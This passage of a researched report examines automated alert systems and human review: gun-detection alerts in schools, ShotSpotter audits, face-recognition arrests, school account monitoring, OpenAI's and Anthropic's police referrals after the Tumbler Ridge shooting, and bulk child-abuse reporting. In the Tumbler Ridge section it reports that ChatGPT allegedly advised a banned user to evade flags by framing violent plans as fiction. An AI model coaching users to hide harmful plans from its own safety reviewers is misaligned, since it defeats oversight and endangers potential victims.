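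The inspector general's recommendations included training twice a year, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and reviewing how many people receive alerts. The number of recipients may matter most. If each recipient independently has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation, the chance that all 15 notice it is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. With three recipients, it is 86%. The district could hold back messages to everyone else until the safety office has decided, which would have delayed them by two minutes in this case. If the gun were real, the principal would have two fewer minutes to lock the doors, so the district might reasonably make an exception when a review takes longer.

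The district said it would adopt the recommendations. It has reminded administrators to take concerns to the safety office, and it has reminded resource officers to follow the after-hours procedure. These reminders help only if people remember them when frightened.

The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police. The lawsuit describes the rest as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. Some of them might have shown a real gun that posed no threat, such as a police officer's. Either way, the safety office's review prevents many needless calls.

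Allen's family believes that race played a part, because he and his friends are Black. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software considers only objects and not a person's race. But software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, and only a comparison of error rates would reveal this. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have alerted the police if the boys had been white, which examining the software cannot show.

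The students filed their lawsuit in November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials and officers. They want the court to bar the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. No court has yet ruled on their claims. Omnilert says its system operated as designed, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*.

### Gunshot sensors in Chicago and New York

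The reviewers in Baltimore County could see the object, but those who review alerts from ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system that many American cities have used, can only listen. Microphones on roofs and lamp posts pick up a bang, and software estimates where it came from and whether it was a shot. Employees of the company that runs the system, now called SoundThinking, then listen to the recording and decide, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police.

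Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). All of them had passed this review. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9%. Leaving out alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 11%. New York City's comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, reported in 2024 that police confirmed shootings after 8% to 20% of alerts in the months he sampled. In June 2023, for example, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings.

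SoundThinking replies that an alert can be correct even when police find no evidence, since a gunman may miss, pick up the cartridge cases and leave before officers arrive. The audits therefore understate the system's precision. The company's own accuracy figure of 97%, which comes from a consultancy it hired, is probably too high. It counts only the errors that police report to the company, and officers who find an empty street have little reason to report one. The true precision probably lies between the two, but it can't be estimated more closely because 82% of New York's alerts that month were unresolved.

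Officers responding to an alert have to act on incomplete information. They expect an armed person at a particular spot, although the reviewer heard only a noise. In January 2024, a Chicago officer responding to an alert shot at and missed a boy who had been setting off fireworks.

Unconfirmed alerts can also affect people long after the sound that triggered them. Chicago's inspector general found that some officers cited the frequency of ShotSpotter alerts in a neighbourhood as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone there. Thousands of alerts that no officer had confirmed could therefore help justify stopping people who were simply in the area. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024.

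### Arrests after face recognition matches

Face recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and returns the faces most like it. In 2018, a shop's security camera filmed a man stealing watches. The Michigan State Police ran a picture from the video through the software and sent Detroit police an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, with a warning that the match was only a lead and not grounds for arrest.

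A Detroit detective put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who had not seen the theft, only the same video. She picked Williams, and her choice went into the request for an arrest warrant as an identification. In January 2020 officers arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. The detective, the contractor and the official who approved the warrant could each have stopped the arrest, but none of them had evidence from any source other than the video.

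A witness who has met the culprit is not necessarily a better check on a face recognition match. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Face recognition software had matched her to a woman on video, and the victim then chose her photo from a line-up. The victim had met the woman in the video, but software that searches for lookalikes tends to find people whom a witness could mistake for the culprit, and a line-up of one lookalike and five strangers makes that mistake easy.

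Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules, which a court can enforce for four years. Police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They need independent evidence first, such as proof that the person was near the scene. The city also agreed to train its officers on the technology's weaknesses and to review every case since 2017 in which police had used a match to get an arrest warrant.

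The rule on line-ups is the most useful part because it removes the step that made a lead look like an identification. But written rules also need enforcement. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people based on matches without independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. It counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide by then. The true number is unknown because police often do not tell suspects that they used the software.

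### Monitoring of school accounts

Many American schools also use software to scan what pupils write in their school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. Gaggle, one of the main suppliers, has employees look at flagged messages before it alerts a school.

The Associated Press reported in August 2025 on a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked in a chat on her school account that they would "kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at an alternative school.

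Her friends knew it was a joke, and the rest of the chat would have suggested that to any reader. But Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so staff had little freedom to just talk to her parents. Gaggle's chief executive told the Associated Press that the school had not used the software as intended, and that he wished it had made the message a "teachable moment". A supplier can hardly expect schools to treat its alerts as early warnings when the law requires them to call the police.

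Figures from two other districts suggest how often such alerts are wrong. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be no problem, including over 200 false alarms about homework. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases in which the authorities took a child for psychiatric examination without consent. Some of those children may have been in real danger and others may have been put through a frightening experience for nothing, but the figures do not show how many were in each group.

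School officials told the Associated Press that the software had saved lives by finding children who were thinking about suicide. This is plausible, since a child may write something that they would never tell a teacher. But nobody knows what those children would have done without the alert, and a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND found little evidence of either benefits or harms. Any benefit also doesn't depend on involving the police, because a counsellor can respond to most warnings of self-harm. A false alarm then leads to an awkward conversation and some loss of privacy for the pupil.

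### Why the cancellation falls behind

In several of these cases, people took an earlier person's action as evidence that someone had checked. The contractor's choice made the software's match look like a witness's identification. The principal's call made an alert that reviewers had rejected look like a new report from someone at the school. This differs from the automation bias that experiments measure, because the last person in the chain may not know that a machine was involved.

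Bayes' rule gives an idea of how large the error can be. Suppose 1% of gun alerts are real, so the odds are 1 to 99. If a principal forwards every alert, her call adds no information, and the police should still think the chance of a gun is 1%. If she checks each image and confirms 90% of real guns and 5% of harmless objects, her call multiplies the odds by 18, which raises the chance of a gun to about 15%. Police would still have good reason to go, and to look before drawing their weapons. An officer who hears only that someone at the school has a gun may treat it as almost certain.

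A cancellation is less likely than an alarm to reach everyone who needs it. Each person who passes on an alarm can bring in someone new, while the cancellation goes only to the original list. The principal told the resource officer, who told the precinct, so a message to the 15 recipients might never have reached the officers in the cars. Most people also feel more urgency about passing on an alarm than its cancellation, because a person who keeps quiet about a real gun may never forgive themselves.

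More training would do little to change this. It would be more reliable to require whoever sends the armed officers to ask where the report came from and whether the alert is still active. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report, which was enough time to phone the safety office.

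## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

People sometimes tell a chatbot about violence they are thinking of committing. If the company's systems flag the conversation, the company can dismiss the flag, ban the user, contact someone close to them, or report them to the police or another authority. In the best-known case, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, banned a user but did not report her, and she later killed eight people.

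### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Information about OpenAI's earlier decision comes from the company, the press and lawsuits whose claims no court has yet tested.

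| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Van Rootselaar describes gun violence to ChatGPT over several days | Press |
| June 2025 | An automated system flags her account, and human reviewers examine it | OpenAI |
| June 2025 | About a dozen employees discuss telling the police, and managers decide against it | Press |
| June 2025 | The safety team formally recommends a referral, and company leaders veto it | Lawsuits |
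| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the account | OpenAI |
| Later | She uses a second account | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | After the police name her, OpenAI finds the second account and tells them about it | OpenAI |

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gives the company's version in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The press account comes mainly from the Wall Street Journal, as summarised by The Decoder, a technology news site. That account does not establish that all dozen employees wanted to call the police. Even Edelson, the plaintiffs' law firm, writes only that some of them did, in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. The lawsuits also claim that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, controlled the decision. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, according to The Straits Times'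 *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, the magazine Mother Jones found that, in chats before the ban, Van Rootselaar had discussed attacking a famous shopping mall. On her second account, ChatGPT reportedly advised her to avoid further flags by presenting her scenarios as fiction and leaving out real places. If that is right, the ban did not stop her from using ChatGPT, and it led her to learn how to hide the details that reviewers look for.

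### Where the lawsuits stand

Seven victims and relatives sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in April 2026, days after Altman apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. Their lawyers chose California because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and because British Columbia's law often awards nothing to the family of a child who is killed, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). Another 30 people sued in September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*).

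British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that the province accuses OpenAI of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting and selling a defective product, and wants the company to pay for a new school.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). No ruling on the request had been reported by early December.

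On 3 December the judge ordered the release of the chat logs, which OpenAI had fought to keep sealed, with narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The release is due on 8 December. Outsiders will then be better able to judge the evidence OpenAI's reviewers had, although, unlike the reviewers, they will know that a shooting followed.

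### How OpenAI reviews a conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which the company published in April, describes the process in roughly these steps:

1. Automated tools, including classifiers and language models, look for signs of violence or other misuse.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour.
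3. The reviewer dismisses the flag or gives it low priority, finds a violation of the rules, or escalates the case.
4. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans the user, looks for their other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
5. Investigators examine a small number of escalated cases in depth, using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
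6. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI may also notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if reviewers see signs of acute distress. Since July it has alerted these parents when it deactivates the teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026).

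The post does not give the number of cases that reach each step. It also does not identify who makes the final decision, which the lawsuits dispute. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the lack of detail.

Human review can also undo a correct flag. In another lawsuit, a San Francisco woman alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged her former partner's account over "mass casualty weapons", and that the company suspended the account but restored it after a person reviewed the case. She says she sent OpenAI evidence in November 2025 that he was harassing her. OpenAI called the situation "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did not follow up. By January the police had arrested him over bomb threats and an assault, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*. If her account is accurate, OpenAI had a source of information outside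 the logs and did not use it.

### From "credible and imminent" to flexible criteria

O'Leary wrote that in June 2025 reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning" by Van Rootselaar. The word "imminent" makes this a hard standard to meet. The attack was eight months away, so even a reviewer who predicted it exactly could have concluded that it was not imminent.

The current standard keeps both adjectives but requires less evidence. OpenAI now accepts that a user may be dangerous without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. In February, O'Leary described this change as having happened "several months ago", although people often date it to the April post. Global News asked for the exact date but did not get one, as reported in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If the change came before the shooting, OpenAI had a closed case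 on file that met the new standard and could have reviewed it again.

In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). A company that lowers its threshold for reporting users to the police should reassess its earlier flags without waiting for a government to ask, at least for users it has banned over violence.

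O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. This is plausible but weak evidence about the new criteria, because everyone at the company now knows what happened. A fairer test would be to remove the names from the old file, mix it with similar files and give them all to reviewers who do not recognise it.

Another case shows why the outcome is a poor guide to whether a company should have reported a user. In summer 2025, OpenAI staff met to work out their criteria using about ten cases, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Mint, an Indian business newspaper. In one case, a Texas teenager spent hours role-playing a shooting of his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him, and as far as its employees know he has not hurt anyone. From what reporters have described, his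 conversations were at least as alarming as Van Rootselaar's. A policy that would have led OpenAI to report her would almost certainly have sent police to him too.

### What a count of referrals can show

Investigators at that meeting wanted to refer far more cases than the 15 to 30 a year that OpenAI reportedly sent to the police at the time, while the company's lawyers wanted more privacy for users. OpenAI has since made over 200 referrals in one quarter, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. At that pace, it would make at least 800 a year, about 27 to 53 times the earlier reported number. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison when it announced the new one in October.

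A lower threshold probably explains much of the rise, but better detection, more users and more violent conversations could all have contributed. The count alone gives neither precision nor recall, because OpenAI has not said how many of the 200 people were really planning violence, and nobody knows how many other people planning violence it missed. The table gives four invented examples, each with 200 referrals.

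| Real plans among the 200 referrals | Real plans among all users | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 10% | 80% |
| 20 | 400 | 10% | 5% |
| 150 | 200 | 75% | 75% |
| 150 | 3,000 | 75% | 5% |

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports of two cases. It has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to including the outcomes of referrals. The most useful figures to add would be how many times police found independent evidence, such as a weapon or a threat sent to the victim, and how many times they found nothing.

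Recall is harder to measure, but OpenAI could learn about it by searching for accounts belonging to every publicly named attacker, which is how it found Van Rootselaar's second account after the police released her name. It could then report how many attackers had used ChatGPT, how many its systems had flagged, and how many it had referred to the police. This would miss plans that never became attacks, but it would count the most important failures.

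### Arrests in 2026

A few referrals have become public, usually because someone was arrested. They are therefore a poor sample of the rest.

| Place and month | Company | Alleged threat | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, May | OpenAI | To kill an ex-girlfriend | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| Brazil, June | OpenAI | To kill his son and attack police | 54 days in custody, then release with an electronic tag |
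| San Antonio, August | Anthropic | To shoot people at a primary school | Arrest on a felony charge |
| San Francisco, August | Anthropic | To attack Anthropic's chief executive | No arrest |
| Florida, September | Anthropic | To shoot up a sheriff's office | Felony charge |
| South Korea, December | Anthropic | To bomb Anthropic's headquarters | Home search, possible charges under review |

The May case is the best evidence that a referral can help. A 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would wait for his ex-girlfriend outside her gym and shoot her if she refused to take him back. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) reports that he also told it she did not know about these threats. She already knew he was dangerous. She had blocked him, and he had kept sending her threatening messages from temporary phone numbers, which detectives could compare with the chat logs. He pleaded guilty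 in August to stalking, written threats to kill and illegal use of a phone. Hindustan Times' *Goldman analyst arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to murder ex-girlfriend* reports that the judge accepted a deal without prison or a formal conviction only after the ex-girlfriend had approved it.

In Brazil, the accused farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

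The woman in the second Florida case, who described her chat with Claude as a diary, reportedly denied that she meant to attack anyone (RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* adds that she allegedly mentioned a new gun the next day, which is a better reason for concern than the threat alone. Florida's law covers only threats made in a way that another person may view, and it is debatable whether a private chat qualifies. If it qualifies because a company's staff can read it, then the company's monitoring is part of what makes the diary entry a crime.

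The South Korean case looks like a false alarm. A man in his 40s wrote on 24 November that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic told the FBI, which told the Korean police. They traced his internet address and searched his flat on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby, but found no explosives. He said he had been angry at Claude's answers and was swearing at it as a joke, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026). The search came eight days after the message, so the referral would have been too slow if the threat had been real and imminent.

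### How the two companies' standards compare

OpenAI's published standard requires an imminent risk of harm to people. Anthropic's privacy policy is broader, allowing disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". In its report on government requests, Anthropic describes emergencies more narrowly, as involving danger of death or serious physical injury.

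These rules cover what Anthropic may disclose but not when it will. It has not explained what criteria led it to refer the South Korean man, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. The omission matters more because two of its four known cases involved threats against Anthropic or its chief executive. Staff may find such threats more credible than equally vague ones against a stranger, and a written standard would help show that they apply the same test to both.

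Anthropic also publishes no count of its referrals. Both companies publish the number of emergency requests they receive from governments (OpenAI received 28 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*), but in those cases the police contacted the company first.

### How likely must an attack be?

British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that one phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting. With eight months' notice, officers might have talked to Van Rootselaar and her family and asked about guns, but they might also have found nothing they could act on.

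The break-even rule used earlier for automatic actions can take this uncertainty into account. Let W be the harm of an unneeded police visit, M the harm of an attack, and e the chance that a visit prevents an attack that would otherwise happen. If the only choices are a referral and doing nothing, a referral does more good than harm when the probability of an attack is above:

W ÷ (W + e × M)

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as an unneeded police visit, and a visit prevents one attack in four. The threshold for reporting a user is then a 1 ÷ 251, or about 0.4%, chance of an attack. A company using this threshold would report some users who had a 99.5% chance of being harmless. Few people would call a 0.5% risk "credible". Anyone who wants companies to report only credible threats, in the ordinary sense of the word, must therefore either accept some preventable deaths or believe that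 unneeded visits do much more harm than assumed here.

Police visits may well do more harm. OpenAI's leaders reportedly worried about the distress to a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. Officers who expect a gun may arrive with their own drawn, as they did with the teenagers handcuffed in Baltimore County. If a visit of that kind is ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to 3.8%. The right standard for the company therefore depends partly on how the police will respond, and the company is justified in making more referrals if they will send two officers for a quiet visit than if they will carry out a raid.

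Every user whose conversations the company scans also loses privacy, not only those whom the police visit.

Reporting may also deter people who need help. Someone disturbed by their own violent thoughts might benefit from talking about them, but will keep quiet if they expect to be reported to the police. Huxiu notes that OpenAI does not refer users who threaten only themselves, which should reassure suicidal users if they know about it. People who do plan violence can also learn to hide their plans or present them as fiction, so every publicised arrest may lower the detector's recall a little. The size of these effects for chatbots is unknown.

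Finally, someone could plant a threat. Hoaxers already phone in false emergencies to send armed police to a victim's home, a practice called swatting. They could do the same through a chatbot by typing threats into a victim's unlocked account or opening an account in the victim's name. None of the cases in the table is known to have been a hoax, but the risk will grow as people learn that threats lead to police visits. Before making a referral, a company can check whether the login came from the user's usual device and location, and whether the threat fits the rest of their conversations. It should tell the police how sure it is of the user's identity.

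The formula also leaves out other options. In many cases that call for more than a ban but less than a police referral, it would be better to contact a parent, a person the user has named in advance, or a local threat assessment team, in which police, schools and mental health workers consider a case together. A ban on its own seems a poor choice for a user who worries reviewers, because it alerts only the user.

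### The therapist's duty to warn

Therapists have faced a similar problem for half a century. In 1969 a student at the University of California told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists who find, or should have found, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Many other states later adopted duties of their own.

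The analyst in Florida would fit this rule well, because he had a particular victim who did not know the plan. Van Rootselaar reportedly discussed a mall, so there was no one person to warn. The original case also shows that telling the police may not be enough. OpenAI's published process covers notifying the police and parents but does not mention warning the person in danger. A company may not know how to reach that person, but it can ask the police to warn them.

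A therapist has met the patient, knows some of their history and will usually see them again. An AI company's reviewer has only text, possibly from an anonymous user, and the company has hundreds of millions of users. These differences support a weaker duty for companies than for therapists, limited to what their reviewers have read. A duty based on what reviewers should have noticed would push companies to monitor users far more closely.

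There is some evidence that a duty to warn can backfire. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states before and after they made this duty mandatory for therapists, and estimated that the laws had increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study, and other differences between the states could have affected the result, but it gives some support to the worry about frightening people away.

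### Who should judge whether a threat is credible?

The company has the conversation, while the police can find out whether the user owns a gun, has a record of violence or has threatened the victim directly. Neither alone has enough information to judge the threat, so it makes sense for the company to decide only whether it deserves checking, and for the police to check it before they do anything forceful.

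This division works only if the police understand what the company is sending them. After the Kenwood alert, each person who passed on the doubtful report made it sound more certain, and the same could happen to a referral passed from a company to the FBI and then to a local force. The company should therefore send the relevant conversation in full, including the chatbot's replies, and state that nobody has verified anything outside it.

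Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, would require companies to send serious threats to a national tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to tell the police. Companies with a reputation to protect would no longer make that decision, and their users would all face the same standard. But companies would report what their algorithms flag, so unless their own reviewers first removed most of the false alarms, the experts could receive reports in bulk, much as financial authorities do from banks.

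### What the law requires

Neither the United States nor Canada required companies to report a user's threat of violence when Van Dort reviewed the law in March 2026. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars providers of electronic communication services from giving the content of messages to the government, but it lets them do so in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. It is unsettled whether the Act covers chatbots. In the December ruling on the chat logs, the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Canadian privacy law also permits emergency disclosure. The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires online platforms to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

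British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called in February for a national minimum threshold for reporting, and Solomon said that AI safety bills, including an update to the privacy law, were in preparation. In September the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked for changes to the Criminal Code so that prosecutors could hold AI companies responsible for crimes their products encourage. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June and later requested a temporary injunction, wants stricter, independently approved guidelines.

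The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could create a duty to report users before any legislature does. If a court finds that OpenAI was negligent in not calling the police, other companies will have to assume that the same rule applies to them. The family of a murdered child can sue over a referral that a company did not make, but someone whom the police visit over a joke has much less to gain from suing. Companies that fear only lawsuits over missed referrals will report too many people. A statute could correct this by setting out what evidence a referral needs, protecting companies that follow the standard in good faith, and requiring them to publish the outcomes of their referrals.

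## What happens when companies report in bulk to public authorities?

OpenAI made about 200 police referrals over violence in one quarter, few enough for someone to prepare each one by hand. But it made 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, and banks file millions of reports about suspicious customers. Reporting of child sexual abuse material and of suspicious bank customers both date from the 1990s, so they offer evidence on what would happen if AI companies had to report dangerous users in the same way.

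### From an upload to a detective

US law does not require online companies to look for child sexual abuse images, but a company that finds one must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC, a nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, the national clearing house for such reports. It adds what information it can, such as the user's likely location, and passes the report to the police.

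Companies detect the images in two ways. Matching compares a file's hash, a short string of characters that identifies it, with the hashes of images that people have already confirmed as abuse. A classifier detects visual signs of abuse, so it can also find images that nobody has confirmed yet. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes using both.

A report can reach the police without anyone looking at the file. *United States v. Johnson* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit appeals court, describes one such case. In 2020 Stephen Johnson saved more than 200 abuse videos to his Google Drive account. Google's software matched some of them to known material and sent 19 reports to NCMEC, whose computers added information and forwarded them to a regional police task force. The task force passed the reports to a detective in Washington, who opened three or four of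 the files in December 2020 and was the first person to look at them since Johnson. Police arrested Johnson ten months later, and a judge sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison.

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, with 61.8 million images, videos and other files, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Five companies sent more than three-quarters of the reports. NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

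OpenAI's share of the total is small but has grown quickly. TechStory gives the company's figures for 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI gives the latest ones.

| First half of | Reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

OpenAI says it may send several reports about one user or one image, so these figures are not counts of offenders. More users, more image uploads and better detection could all have contributed to the rise.

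New legal duties also increase volume. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, as well as abuse images. Companies' trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC considers the new number a more realistic reflection of the crime. Some of the rise may come from cautious companies reporting doubtful cases, but we cannot tell this from the number of reports alone.

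### Why it matters whether an employee looked

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before a search, but it does not restrict private companies. If a private party has already searched something, police may look again at what that party saw without getting a warrant. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1984 to a package that FedEx employees had opened before they called federal agents. Courts now disagree about whether a company counts as having seen a file when only its computer has matched it.

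The leading ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to images that employees had classified earlier. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the attachments, but an officer in San Diego did, without a warrant. Google's report gave only a category for each image. By opening the attachments, the officer learned what each image showed, and he used his descriptions to get a warrant for Wilson's email account.

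The judges decided that the officer had learned more than Google knew and had intruded further on Wilson's privacy. A Google employee had once looked at someone else's copy, but this made no difference because Fourth Amendment rights belong to each person separately. The judges overturned Wilson's conviction, although a California state court had accepted the search of the same four images.

The federal appeals courts for the Second and Fourth Circuits agree with the Ninth. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits do not require a warrant after an exact match, and the Eleventh joined them in July 2026. The legal blog post *CA11* quotes the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning that matching merely saves one person the trouble of confirming what another has already concluded. The D.C. Circuit left the question open in Johnson's case, partly because Google's video software also flags altered and partial copies.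 It upheld his conviction because a magistrate judge had later told the detective that he needed no warrant, and the detective had relied on that in good faith.

Even when police need a warrant, they can often get one. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Maher* suggests that a match may well be sufficient grounds. But an officer has to write the application before finding out whether the file is urgent. Having an employee look at the image first adds little to the accuracy of an exact match, but it can save the police that work. The drawback is that the employee is exposed to the image.

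Review by the company is more valuable when a classifier flags a new image than when a file matches a known one. The courts that accept matching do so because an employee has already viewed the same file. Nobody at the company has viewed a new image, so the courts' reasoning would not cover it.

### Tips that police cannot use

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* summarises a 2024 study based on interviews with 66 people in technology companies, police forces and child protection groups. It says officers were overwhelmed by reports, but their main difficulty was choosing among them. For example, two reports might each describe a person who uploaded a single abuse image. Investigating one might lead nowhere, while investigating the other might reveal that the uploader is still abusing a child, but nothing in either report shows officers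 which to investigate first.

Some companies made this worse by leaving parts of the form blank. The form has a box for memes, meaning illegal images that people share in outrage or as a bad joke. If a company neither ticks the box nor views the file, police can spend a lot of time on a case that wasn't worth investigating. The people interviewed still considered the CyberTipline enormously valuable because it leads to the rescue of children and the arrest of abusers.

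NCMEC has limited power to demand better reports. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that NCMEC is a government entity or agent. If it told companies what to look for, they might become government agents too, and their scans would then count as warrantless searches. NCMEC is therefore reluctant to put best-practice advice in writing, so new staff at one company have to learn from another company.

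Report quality was still a problem in 2025. More than 10% of companies' reports lacked the information needed to work out where the offence took place. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million reports of possible abuse images in data for training AI, and NCMEC found nothing in them about an offender or victim that police could act on. Companies also rarely mark images as AI-generated, so police may search for a child who does not exist. The reporting form has had an option to mark such images since October 2023. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos that its staff identified between 2023 and 2025, while companies had marked just over 11,000.

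Investigators have also complained about automated tips. The Guardian reported in February 2026 that officers in the US task forces on child exploitation described many tips from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, as "junk".

The video-generation company Runway reviews every flag by hand before reporting, and sent 516 reports in 2025, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*. A much larger company could not easily do this, but it could review new images by hand and leave exact matches to known ones to software.

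### What OpenAI's classifier reduced by 48%

Better detectors can reduce the work of reviewing new images. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released an abuse-image classifier, developed with NCMEC, which vetted organisations can use for free. It scores each image so that reviewers can start with the most likely cases.

News reports disagree about what the classifier cut by 48%. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* says it was false flags. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*, which draws on OpenAI's announcement, says it was all flagged images, compared with OpenAI's current tool, with about the same number of abusive images found. The second account also fits OpenAI's statement that a flagged image is now about twice as likely to show abuse. If the current tool flags 100 images and the new one flags 52,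 with the same number of abusive images among them, precision rises by a factor of 100 ÷ 52, or about 1.9.

In a test on images from real use, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's alerts as new abuse material. At the same precision, about 37 of the 52 flagged images would be abusive and 15 would be false flags. The old tool's 100 flags would have included about 63 false ones, so false flags would have fallen by about 77%. This estimate is rough because the two figures may come from different tests.

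More than a quarter of the alerts in that test were not confirmed as new abuse material, so a company that sent them all to NCMEC without review would accuse many innocent people. OpenAI says people must still check the results.

### The father whom Google reported

Human review of a new image can also fail, as Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2022. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, identified only as Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone automatically copied the photos to Google's servers. Two days later Google locked his account, cutting off his access to his email, contacts and phone service.

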